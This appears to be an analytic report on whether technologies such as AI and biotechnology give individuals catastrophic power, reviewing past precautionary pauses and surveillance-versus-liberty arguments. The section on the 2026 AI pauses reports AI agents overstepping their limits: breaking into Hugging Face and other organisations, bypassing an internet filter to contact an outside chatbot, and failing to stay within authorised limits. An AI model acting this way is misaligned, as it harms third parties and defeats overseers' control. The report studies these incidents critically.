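The trial is therefore compatible with the developers' position that they can't rule out serious help to novices. It gives reason to think that mid-2025 models helped most novices only a little. Showing that a 2026 model is safe would take another trial, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

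Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people. They also thought that chance would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' success.

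That answer is surprising given the 2025 forecasts, in which good test results, together with a few other abilities, multiplied the estimated risk by five. A fivefold gain at the laboratory bench should be more alarming than a high score on a written test. The forecasters were answering different questions in the two exercises, so their answers don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that the experts of 2025 may have expected too much from the tests. The superforecasters' better record here is also a modest reason to trust their lower figures for 2100, though a trial that ends within months is much easier to predict.

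### Attacks on computer networks

AI has probably increased individuals' power more in hacking than in biology, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself. A novice with an unrestricted hacking model needs little more than access to it and a target, whereas a novice in the biology trial still had to handle the cells.

The strongest statement by a developer so far is OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its Critical level, which was based partly on the model's skill at finding software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can link many separate steps into one attack on a simulated company network, which is a different ability. A model that succeeds can plan and recover from setbacks. But a simulated network may lack staff who notice intruders and lock them out, so success there does not establish that the model would defeat a well-defended company.

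The break-in at Hugging Face removes some of that doubt, since the agents got into a real company's systems. But it is poor evidence of what one person can do, because the agents ran on a leading AI company's computers and no human attacker had directed them at the target. A lone criminal would have less computing power and, if the safeguards on released products hold, a less helpful model. How long that remains true depends on how soon others can reproduce the ability without the safeguards.

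Criminals break into networks every day, so people are clearly willing to carry out cyberattacks. It is less certain how much harm an attack can do. No cyberattack is known to have killed people on anything close to a catastrophic scale. Joy thought the worst outcome was a disabled machine or network, which looks too optimistic now that hospitals and power grids depend on computers. But to kill a million people, an attacker would have to keep essential services down for a long time while engineers worked to restore them. Tests of whether a model can break into a network do not measure whether it could sustain that kind of disruption.

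### Nanotechnology, neuroscience and robotics

There is very little evidence for the other three families. No self-copying nanomachine is known to exist, so apparently nobody could release one. A forecast would have to start with whether such a machine is possible, and past attacks provide no evidence about that.

Neuroscience offers no record to study either, because nobody has demonstrated a way for a small group to harm a million people with it.

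Armed groups already use robotic weapons in the form of cheap drones. Each drone kills few people, however, and an attacker who wanted to kill a million would need an arsenal that only a state could easily buy or build. The larger fear is of machines that act on their own goals. Torres lists superintelligence among the culprits rather than the weapons, and Sotos would count any machine able to end civilisation as another member of *E*. The share of such machines that would try depends on how their developers trained them, and it can't be estimated from the behaviour of human attackers.

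## What early action has achieved in past cases

People who agreed on how much power individuals have gained could still disagree about whether early action does any good. The record is hard to interpret because when a government acts and no disaster follows, supporters credit the action and critics say there was never any danger. In the standing example, suppose the true chance of the event without the programme is one in a thousand a year. Fifty years would pass without the event about 95% of the time without the programme and about 96% of the time with it, so fifty years without the event would be almost no evidence that the programme worked.

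A good decision can have a bad outcome. A doctor who treats suspected meningitis before the test results arrive is right to do so, even if the patient only has a cold. Each case below therefore needs separate judgements of the choice, given what people knew at the time, and of what it achieved.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to insert DNA into *E. coli* from a virus that causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Nobody had evidence either way on whether the bacteria would spread cancer.

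In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. For some work, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in June 1976. ORF Middle East also credits the meeting with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

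Berg later reported that scientists observed the moratorium. It delayed some experiments by about seven months, and the rules that followed hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to Porton Down, a British military site, to find a secure enough laboratory. The rules did not cover genes built from chemicals, which the company Genentech used to produce the insulin first.

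The feared danger now looks small. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus almost never infected mice, and by then the agency had begun to relax its rules. The moratorium probably prevented no disaster, but it was a sound decision because scientists did not know how dangerous the work was, the delay was short, and they had arranged a meeting to end it. James Watson, who signed the letter, came to regret it, but mainly because of evidence that nobody had in 1974.

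### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list the reasons officials took it seriously. New strains had typically appeared at low levels late in one season and spread widely the next, and none had ever appeared without a major epidemic. One theory held that pandemics came every eleven years, which would put the next in 1977, and another that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

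David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population and starting vaccinations as soon as possible. President Ford agreed in March and asked Congress for $135 million. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the programme broke even at about a 4% chance of a pandemic like 1957's, or a 7% chance of one like 1968's.

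Ford had no such probability to compare with these figures. *Super-Empowering Technologies and Totalitarian Risks* takes a range of 2–20% from the *Wall Street Journal*, but Ford's advisers did not give him that range. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg examined the affair for the next health secretary. *Reflections*, a chapter of their report, describes Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, as proud of having refused to put a number on the danger. Some of the scientists did estimate the odds, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. Officials told Ford that a pandemic was a strong possibility of unknown probability. A possibility of unknown size never goes away, so he had no grounds for changing course when the summer passed quietly.

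Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it. Manufacturers had to order eggs within weeks to have vaccine by autumn, but officials didn't have to decide in March whether to use it. Russell Alexander, a member of the CDC's advisory committee, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to Hansen and Tickner, Sencer and a few colleagues discussed this during a coffee break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. In 1957, people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. Neustadt and Fineberg would have set a trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Officials in some sceptical states told them afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months.

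No second outbreak of swine flu occurred. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people before the CDC suspended it in December, because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The federal government had spent over $100 million and states and cities about $24 million, and compensation added another $83 million. Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* also describes a gradual loss of credibility for public health authorities.

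Sencer may still have been right to hurry, despite these side effects. The syndrome affected between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of the people vaccinated. At that rate, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have led to 1,000 to 2,000 cases and perhaps 60 to 110 deaths. Suppose that vaccinating early would save half the victims of a pandemic, and waiting to vaccinate from a stockpile would save a quarter. In a pandemic like the one in 1968, which killed about 33,000 Americans, waiting would lead to about 8,000 more deaths. On those assumptions, immediate vaccination saves more lives if the chance of a pandemic is above about 1.3%, which is below the 2–20% range.

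But that range reflects what experts thought early on. By October the virus had not reappeared, six British volunteers deliberately infected with it had had at most minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys suggested that the disease was mild. The chance may well have fallen below 1.3%. Sencer said he had reconsidered the programme three times, but Neustadt and Fineberg point out that nobody had written down the assumptions that a review could test. Alexander had asked, in effect, what evidence would change the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg thought this question was the best substitute for odds when doctors would not give them.

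Making the vaccine was reasonable despite the disappointing outcome, but committing in March to inject it was a poor decision regardless of what the virus did next. Neither decision prevented a pandemic, because none was coming. The campaign did leave behind a national disease surveillance system.

When another swine flu arrived in 2009, the United States already had a pandemic plan and 50 million courses of antiviral drugs. *Heading off the next pandemic* credits these with helping to control the outbreak, though it must also have helped that the virus was milder than people had feared. Oliver argues that British ministers' dislike of unknown odds led them to buy too much vaccine and use antivirals too widely, at an extra cost of perhaps £500 million.

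### How often alarms are false

Swine flu is a favourite example of critics who think that precaution usually wastes money. For the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and checked each against later science. To count as a real false alarm, regulators had to have acted on the danger, and later evidence had to show with high confidence that it did not exist. Their list sorts the cases as follows:

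| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The measure traded one risk for another | 6 |
| A real false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner identify four false alarms: swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case of a crop disease, which then returned in a milder form. They conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

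The review is good evidence that critics' lists are unreliable, but much weaker evidence of how often precaution responds to a false alarm. Its cases came mainly from a few books by critics, not from a random sample of regulations, so 4 in 88 is not the rate of false alarms among precautionary measures. Among the cases with a settled verdict on whether the danger existed, four were false alarms and 28 were real dangers, which makes one in eight a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting also involves judgement. For example, they class monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators still allow, as a real danger.

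The sample is also limited for this report's purposes because nearly all the cases concern chemicals, food, medicines and pollution, where millions of people had been exposed and scientists could count the sick. A technology that nobody builds produces no such evidence. If governments ban an organism they fear is dangerous and nobody makes it, scientists may never establish with high confidence that it would have been harmless, so the ban could hardly ever count as a false alarm by this definition.

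### The nanotechnology alarm

Fear of self-copying nanomachines, which peaked between about 2000 and 2004, falls into the same gap. The ETC Group called for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials and a United Nations convention with the power to evaluate, accept or reject new technologies. It complained that a 400-page American report on converging technologies used the word "risk" six times and never mentioned the precautionary principle. Governments adopted neither proposal. The proposed American budget for 2004 increased the Department of Agriculture's nanotechnology spending by 900%, to $10 million.

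Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology in 2004. They saw no sign that self-copying machines were coming and rejected a moratorium, but recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals until tests showed otherwise. The same year Eric Drexler, whose book had popularised the fear of such machines, argued that useful nanotechnology would not need self-copying machines.

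No such machine has appeared. The engineering was too hard, and restraint played no part because there was none. The 2004 review cost little, and it distinguished a distant danger from a nearer one that regulators could test.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The kind of gain-of-function research that worries people gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. After two teams did this with bird flu in 2011, influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause that ended up lasting about a year. A larger pause followed accidents at American government laboratories in 2014. Dozens of CDC workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu strain, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

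In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Earlier accidents had shown that mistakes happen even in secure laboratories, but none involved enhanced viruses, so they could not be used to estimate how likely such a virus was to escape. The pause stopped 21 projects. The NIH later exempted 10 of them, including work to develop animals in which to test treatments for MERS. The exemptions are a fair indication of how much useful work a broad pause can stop, since officials decided that nearly half of the projects should continue.

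The government used the pause to commission a long analysis of risks and benefits, and an advisory board made recommendations in 2016. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and a health department committee became responsible for reviewing the riskiest proposals before they were funded. It reviewed only a handful over the next five years.

The pause is unlikely to be the reason that no American laboratory caused a pandemic. Even if the halted projects carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one each year, stopping them for three years would have prevented a pandemic with a probability of 0.3%. The pause did show that a funder can quickly stop work that depends on its money, without inspectors. But it did not apply to privately funded laboratories or most foreign ones. It also covered only experiments that met its definition, and in 2016 the NIH decided that the bat coronavirus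 experiments an American organisation was funding in Wuhan with an NIH grant did not. Critics have attacked that decision ever since, although nobody has shown that those experiments produced the virus behind COVID-19.

US policy on gain-of-function research is still unsettled. In May 2024 the White House published broader rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding for it in the United States until a new policy was in place. He gave officials 120 days to write the policy, and they missed the deadline. A pause that depends on new rules lasts as long as it takes to write them, and researchers could not tell which experiments this one covered.

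### Mirror life

Most of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

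In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. According to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*, they wrote that nobody should create one unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life "would not pose extraordinary dangers". They thought creating one was at least a decade away.

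A 1992 letter in the same journal had already warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks* to a workshop). Work continued despite the letter, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for research towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The later warning came with 299 pages of analysis, and some of its signatories had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Its lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of the four principal investigators on the 2019 grant.

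Those researchers stopped, and the signatories did not believe that anyone else was actively trying. Institutions have since moved from discussion towards advice:

- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium, and Britain's main public research funder issued guidance, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what participants said and is not a consensus finding.
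- In WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), published in February, the World Health Organization explained the subject to the public.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* asks for international guardrails well before anyone can make a mirror organism. BBC Science Focus adds that the board found the ability to do so growing, since laboratories had already built some of the parts.

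None of these bodies can forbid the work. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* calls the result a moratorium that has held, while The Biologist reports a complaint that no moratorium followed. Both descriptions are fair, because the people best placed to do the work have given it up, but only voluntarily. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

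People who accept that mirror life is dangerous disagree about what to do next. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would begin with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and regulate the enabling technologies later. At an American workshop described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), participants discussed how governance could develop along with the science rather than whether anyone should ever do the work. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) rejects that approach. It argues that waiting for a trigger before acting would be useless, because there would be few reliable warning signs and containment might fail with the first successful experiment. It recommends that the United States renounce mirror life even if other countries are suspected of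 pursuing it, and bring China into shared risk assessments early. It also warns against secrecy, which could start a race to create mirror life.

The danger is unproven, because nobody has seen how a mirror bacterium behaves. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports British government advisers' view that the reversed structure that hides such a bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. But the scientists' decision not to make one looks good even if the danger turns out to be small, because it gives up so little. Chemists can still make mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and may make useful drugs, without assembling a living cell.

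It is too early to credit the warning with preventing anything. If the technology is ten years off, no mirror bacterium would exist in 2026 even without the warning. So far, the warning has affected funding and careers.

### The AI pauses of 2026

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months, and no leading company did so. The companies initiated the pauses of 2026 themselves, after their systems had done damage.

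OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

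On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes the pause to this incident, whereas the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI said it would restart training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it resumed when it judged its new controls good enough.

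The decisions look sound, since the company had direct evidence that its controls had failed. Their effect is less clear. The August pause gave engineers time to tighten security, yet another agent escaped about three weeks after the largest run resumed. The tighter controls may have made that escape smaller or quicker to catch, but outsiders can't tell because the company itself decided when to resume.

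One company's pause did not bind the others. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Meta delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

### Talks and declarations

In 2014, governments began United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision. They agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019. The forum works by consensus, so any military power can block a treaty, and the talks have not produced one. Meanwhile, armies have put more autonomy into the drones they use in war. Armies fear that abstaining would make them lose to an enemy that uses these weapons, and inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software requires human approval to attack.

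UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, after work that began in 2021. It asks states to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it came before neurotechnology had caused any mass harm. But the recommendation is not binding, and it is too recent to have a track record. According to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, said that countries still had to put its principles into effect through national legislation.

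An older case suggests caution about such texts. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee advised against genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit (UN News, 2015). Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and most scientists condemned him. The norm survived, but it did not stop the first person determined to break it.

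### Which conditions went with restraint that held

The table leaves out the swine flu campaign, because it was a programme rather than an act of restraint, and nanomachines, because nobody could have built them.

| Case | Who could do the work | Cost of abstaining | How close the technology was | Ability to check | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small field, mostly on public money | Months of delay | Already possible | Informal, among colleagues | Yes, until rules replaced it |
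| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Specialist laboratories in several countries | Delayed research, some of it medical | Already possible | Good for American grants, poor elsewhere | Yes for funded work, with exemptions |
| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Low for most scientists | Nearly possible | Poor | No, one scientist broke it |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | A few laboratories | Low | At least a decade away | Fair while few groups have the skills | So far, but untested |
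| AI training, 2026 | Several rich companies | Very high | In use | Mostly the companies' own reports | For weeks, one company at a time |
| Autonomous weapons, from 2014 | Many states | Possible military defeat | In use | Very poor | No agreement to keep |

The sacrifice that restraint required best distinguishes these cases. Restraint held longest where scientists gave up a narrow set of experiments and kept the rest of their field, and it was weakest where abstaining meant losing a market or a war. Acting while a technology is still distant helps keep the sacrifice small, because nobody has yet built a business on it, but this wasn't essential, since biologists in 1974 gave up experiments they could have done immediately.

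Verification seems to have mattered less than one might expect, at least over short periods. The recombinant DNA moratorium had no inspectors, yet it lasted seven months among people who knew one another and depended on the same funders. Nobody expected it to last for decades, whereas a permanent ban on mirror life would have to stay in force after everyone who signed the warning had retired.

Mint lists five conditions behind the restraint on mirror life: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its position on developing the technology first, and the pioneers could be persuaded to give up their own work. It suggests that all five were needed, but one case can't show that. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a technology without commercial money usually has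 a small community. Asilomar is a partial test, because restraint held there even though the participants did not agree that the harm would be uncontainable. However, Asilomar took place just before commercial money entered the field with the founding of Genentech in 1976. AI in 2026 fails at least Mint's conditions on commercial money and competition between states.

The White House imposed the gain-of-function pause by withholding funding. In the other cases where restraint held, even if only for a few weeks, the people who could do the work chose to stop. None of the cases tests restraint against someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, and the gene-edited twins show that a norm may not stop even one ambitious scientist. With mirror life, one such person would be enough to cause a catastrophe. That is an argument for turning the present agreement into controls on funding and materials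 while only a few laboratories have the skills and the scientists who would be subject to the controls are asking for them.

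## Whether prevention or catastrophe is the greater danger to liberty

Controls on funding and materials restrict a few laboratories, but other preventive measures would affect everyone, and people who care about liberty may fear those measures more than the technology. The 2009 essay suggests that a catastrophe might itself end liberty, which would give even people who distrust governments a reason to want prevention.

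*Super-Empowering Technologies and Totalitarian Risks* makes this case mostly through questions. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Someone releases an engineered pathogen, and nobody knows who did it or where to find them.
2. Survivors expect a second, worse attack. Rumours spread that another pathogen, slower to cause symptoms, is already circulating. Catching the culprit doesn't end the fear, because many other people could do the same.
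3. Voters and political leaders give up privacy and political freedom in search of safety.
4. The resulting regime keeps itself in power, perhaps for ever.

If all four hold, people who value liberty should favour prevention now.

The first two premises are plausible. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on the scientist it blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, and a pathogen that spreads between people could be harder to trace. As evidence for the third, the blogger cites the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942 and the Bush administration's interrogations and wiretapping after September 2001, and stresses that such measures had wide and lasting public support.

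But in 1942 the majority took freedom from about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, rather than giving up its own. The interrogations after 2001 were also imposed on people outside the majority, as was the indefinite detention of migrants, which the Patriot Act allowed 45 days after the attacks (Cremer and Kemp 2021, *Democratising Risk*). Wiretapping is a better example of people giving up their own freedom, because anyone could be wiretapped. So these cases show that frightened people will accept repression of a minority, but they are weaker evidence that people will accept total control over themselves.

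### Whether emergency powers end

The internments ended with the war. The government lifted the exclusion orders in January 1945 and closed the last camp in 1946, and in 1988 Congress apologised and paid compensation. The measures of 2001 lasted longer. President Obama banned the harshest interrogation methods in 2009, and in 2015 Congress stopped the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But Congress has repeatedly renewed the law behind PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

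Cremer and Kemp report that governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before. By 2023 most had withdrawn their lockdowns and travel bans. Hungary's government let its COVID-19 emergency run out in 2022, but only after declaring a new one over the war in Ukraine. COVID-19 killed more than enough people to count as a catastrophe, and no established democracy became a lasting dictatorship because of it. This is only weak evidence against the argument, since few people expected an unknown enemy to release another virus.

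The strongest historical case, which the blogger doesn't mention, is the fire at the German parliament in February 1933. Hitler's government blamed a communist plot and suspended civil liberties by decree the next day. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. The fire killed nobody, which suggests that the size of an attack matters less than who is in power when it happens.

Even that regime lasted only twelve years, so the fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose every pandemic of this kind led to emergency rule, one emergency in ten became a dictatorship, and one such dictatorship in a hundred lasted indefinitely. Then one pandemic in a thousand would end liberty for good. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks the true figure is much higher needs to explain what would keep the regime from falling as others have.

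### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The opposite worry is that preserving present liberties will make a catastrophe unavoidable. Its main source is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

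Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but he imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but dismissed physicists would guess why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It also couldn't remove all the glass and metal. Among billions of people, some would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or to extort money.

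Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

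He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | How devastation happens | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and some do | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Many people each do slight harm, which adds up | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
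| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | More caution by whoever uses it first |

Deliberate misuse of a super-empowering technology is a Type-1 problem. Bostrom argues that a general defence would require states to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software would analyse the recordings as they arrived and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people that comes to $1.1 trillion a year, over a hundred times the budget of the standing programme. Bostrom thinks savings on crime could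 cover the cost.

Waiting until the danger is clear might not work, because such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. One answer is to build it early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could turn on. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone could use it, but leaves open how well that would work.

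### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it provides a reason for more surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He doesn't say whether the reason outweighs the objections. He would start with narrower steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, tracking of key materials and equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

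Cremer and Kemp call universal surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum post critical of Bostrom's paper, makes a similar correction. But the paper's summary for policymakers says that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention exists. An official who read only the summary could easily miss how conditional the argument is.

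The philosopher Huemer (2020) reasons that tools that can do great good can usually also do great harm, so if technology keeps advancing, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. By the same reasoning, though, tools for protection should also grow more powerful. In Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), Torres finds Bostrom's monitoring system dystopian but suggests it may still be better than one global catastrophe after another. That is probably true if those are the only two choices, but most replies to Bostrom deny that they are.

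### Lasting totalitarianism as a catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan counts permanent tyranny as a global catastrophe in its own right. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which happens to equal the break-even probability in the standing example.

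In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan explained why earlier totalitarian regimes didn't last. The Nazi regime lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to open its economy after Mao. The main difficulty is succession. A regime needs heirs who share its founder's beliefs, but to keep up with foreign rivals it has to expose those heirs to the outside world, where they may stop believing. Caplan therefore saw danger in any technology that solves the problem of succession, and in any movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

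This reasoning also weakens the 2009 argument. A frightened electorate can create a tyranny in one country, but that tyranny would still have foreign rivals. It could last forever only if the panic produced similar regimes almost everywhere, or if one state conquered the rest. Strong global governance of the kind Bostrom describes could allow a national tyranny to become a worldwide one. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the excuse for world government, though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

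New technology could make past failures a poor guide. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) argues that dictators could use advanced AI to watch their populations and entrench their rule, perhaps indefinitely. The organisation's profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes, however, that such a regime would need to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Althaus reports that Stephen Clare, who wrote on the subject for 80,000 Hours, put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks a broader outcome, in which such a regime controls a substantial part of humanity's future, is considerably more likely. He also seems to doubt Clare's claim that other countries have strong reasons to stop a rising totalitarian power. Clare's and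 Caplan's estimates are for different events, but they differ by a factor of 1,500, so the probability of lasting tyranny is at least as uncertain as that of the event in the standing example.

### The danger of exceptional measures

Cremer and Kemp worry about what governments will do in the name of preventing extinction. They describe a "stomp reflex", in which rulers respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and hiding how they use them. Governments can justify more when people are more afraid, and no fear is larger than extinction. Their best precedent is nuclear weapons, where the danger of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack and to build up secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. Cremer and Kemp doubt that either change made the country safer.

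They also dispute the psychology behind the 2009 argument. They say disaster research shows that mass panic is a myth but that elites do panic. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after controlling for severity. That result may not apply to an engineered pandemic, and governments with broad emergency powers may differ in other ways that lead to more deaths. But if leaders are more likely to panic than the public, the danger described in the third premise comes mainly from leaders.

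Surveillance may not even deliver the promised safety. Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This doesn't show that Bostrom's system would fail, because it would watch people far more closely. Cremer and Kemp add that the worst dangers often come from those who control the surveillance, such as armies, powerful states and large technology firms.

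Their remedy is democracy, with citizens' assemblies deliberating about which risks to take and ordinary citizens approving major policies. They also think governments can halt dangerous technologies outright, and cite a 1976 convention that seems to have ended research on weather modification as a weapon.

The blogger's examples weaken the case for this remedy, because the measures he deplores were popular. A vote in 1942 might well have approved the internments. Deliberation is more likely to protect minorities if it happens before an attack, when people can set expiry dates for emergency powers and authorize courts to end them. Such rules would address the third premise directly, without a new surveillance system, though Germany's experience in 1933 suggests that a government already hostile to democracy would ignore them.

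### Finding the black balls and reducing the residual

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, proposes two additions to Bostrom's list of remedies. He objects that invention is not a blind draw from an urn, because each technology depends on earlier ones. Researchers could therefore map these dependencies and identify the dangerous branches in advance.

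With such a map, governments could restrict a few branches instead of watching everyone. But it would be least reliable for discoveries that surprise the experts, the kind Bostrom's urn best describes. A detailed public map would also show attackers where to look, the same objection Esvelt raised to a ranked list of dangerous viruses.

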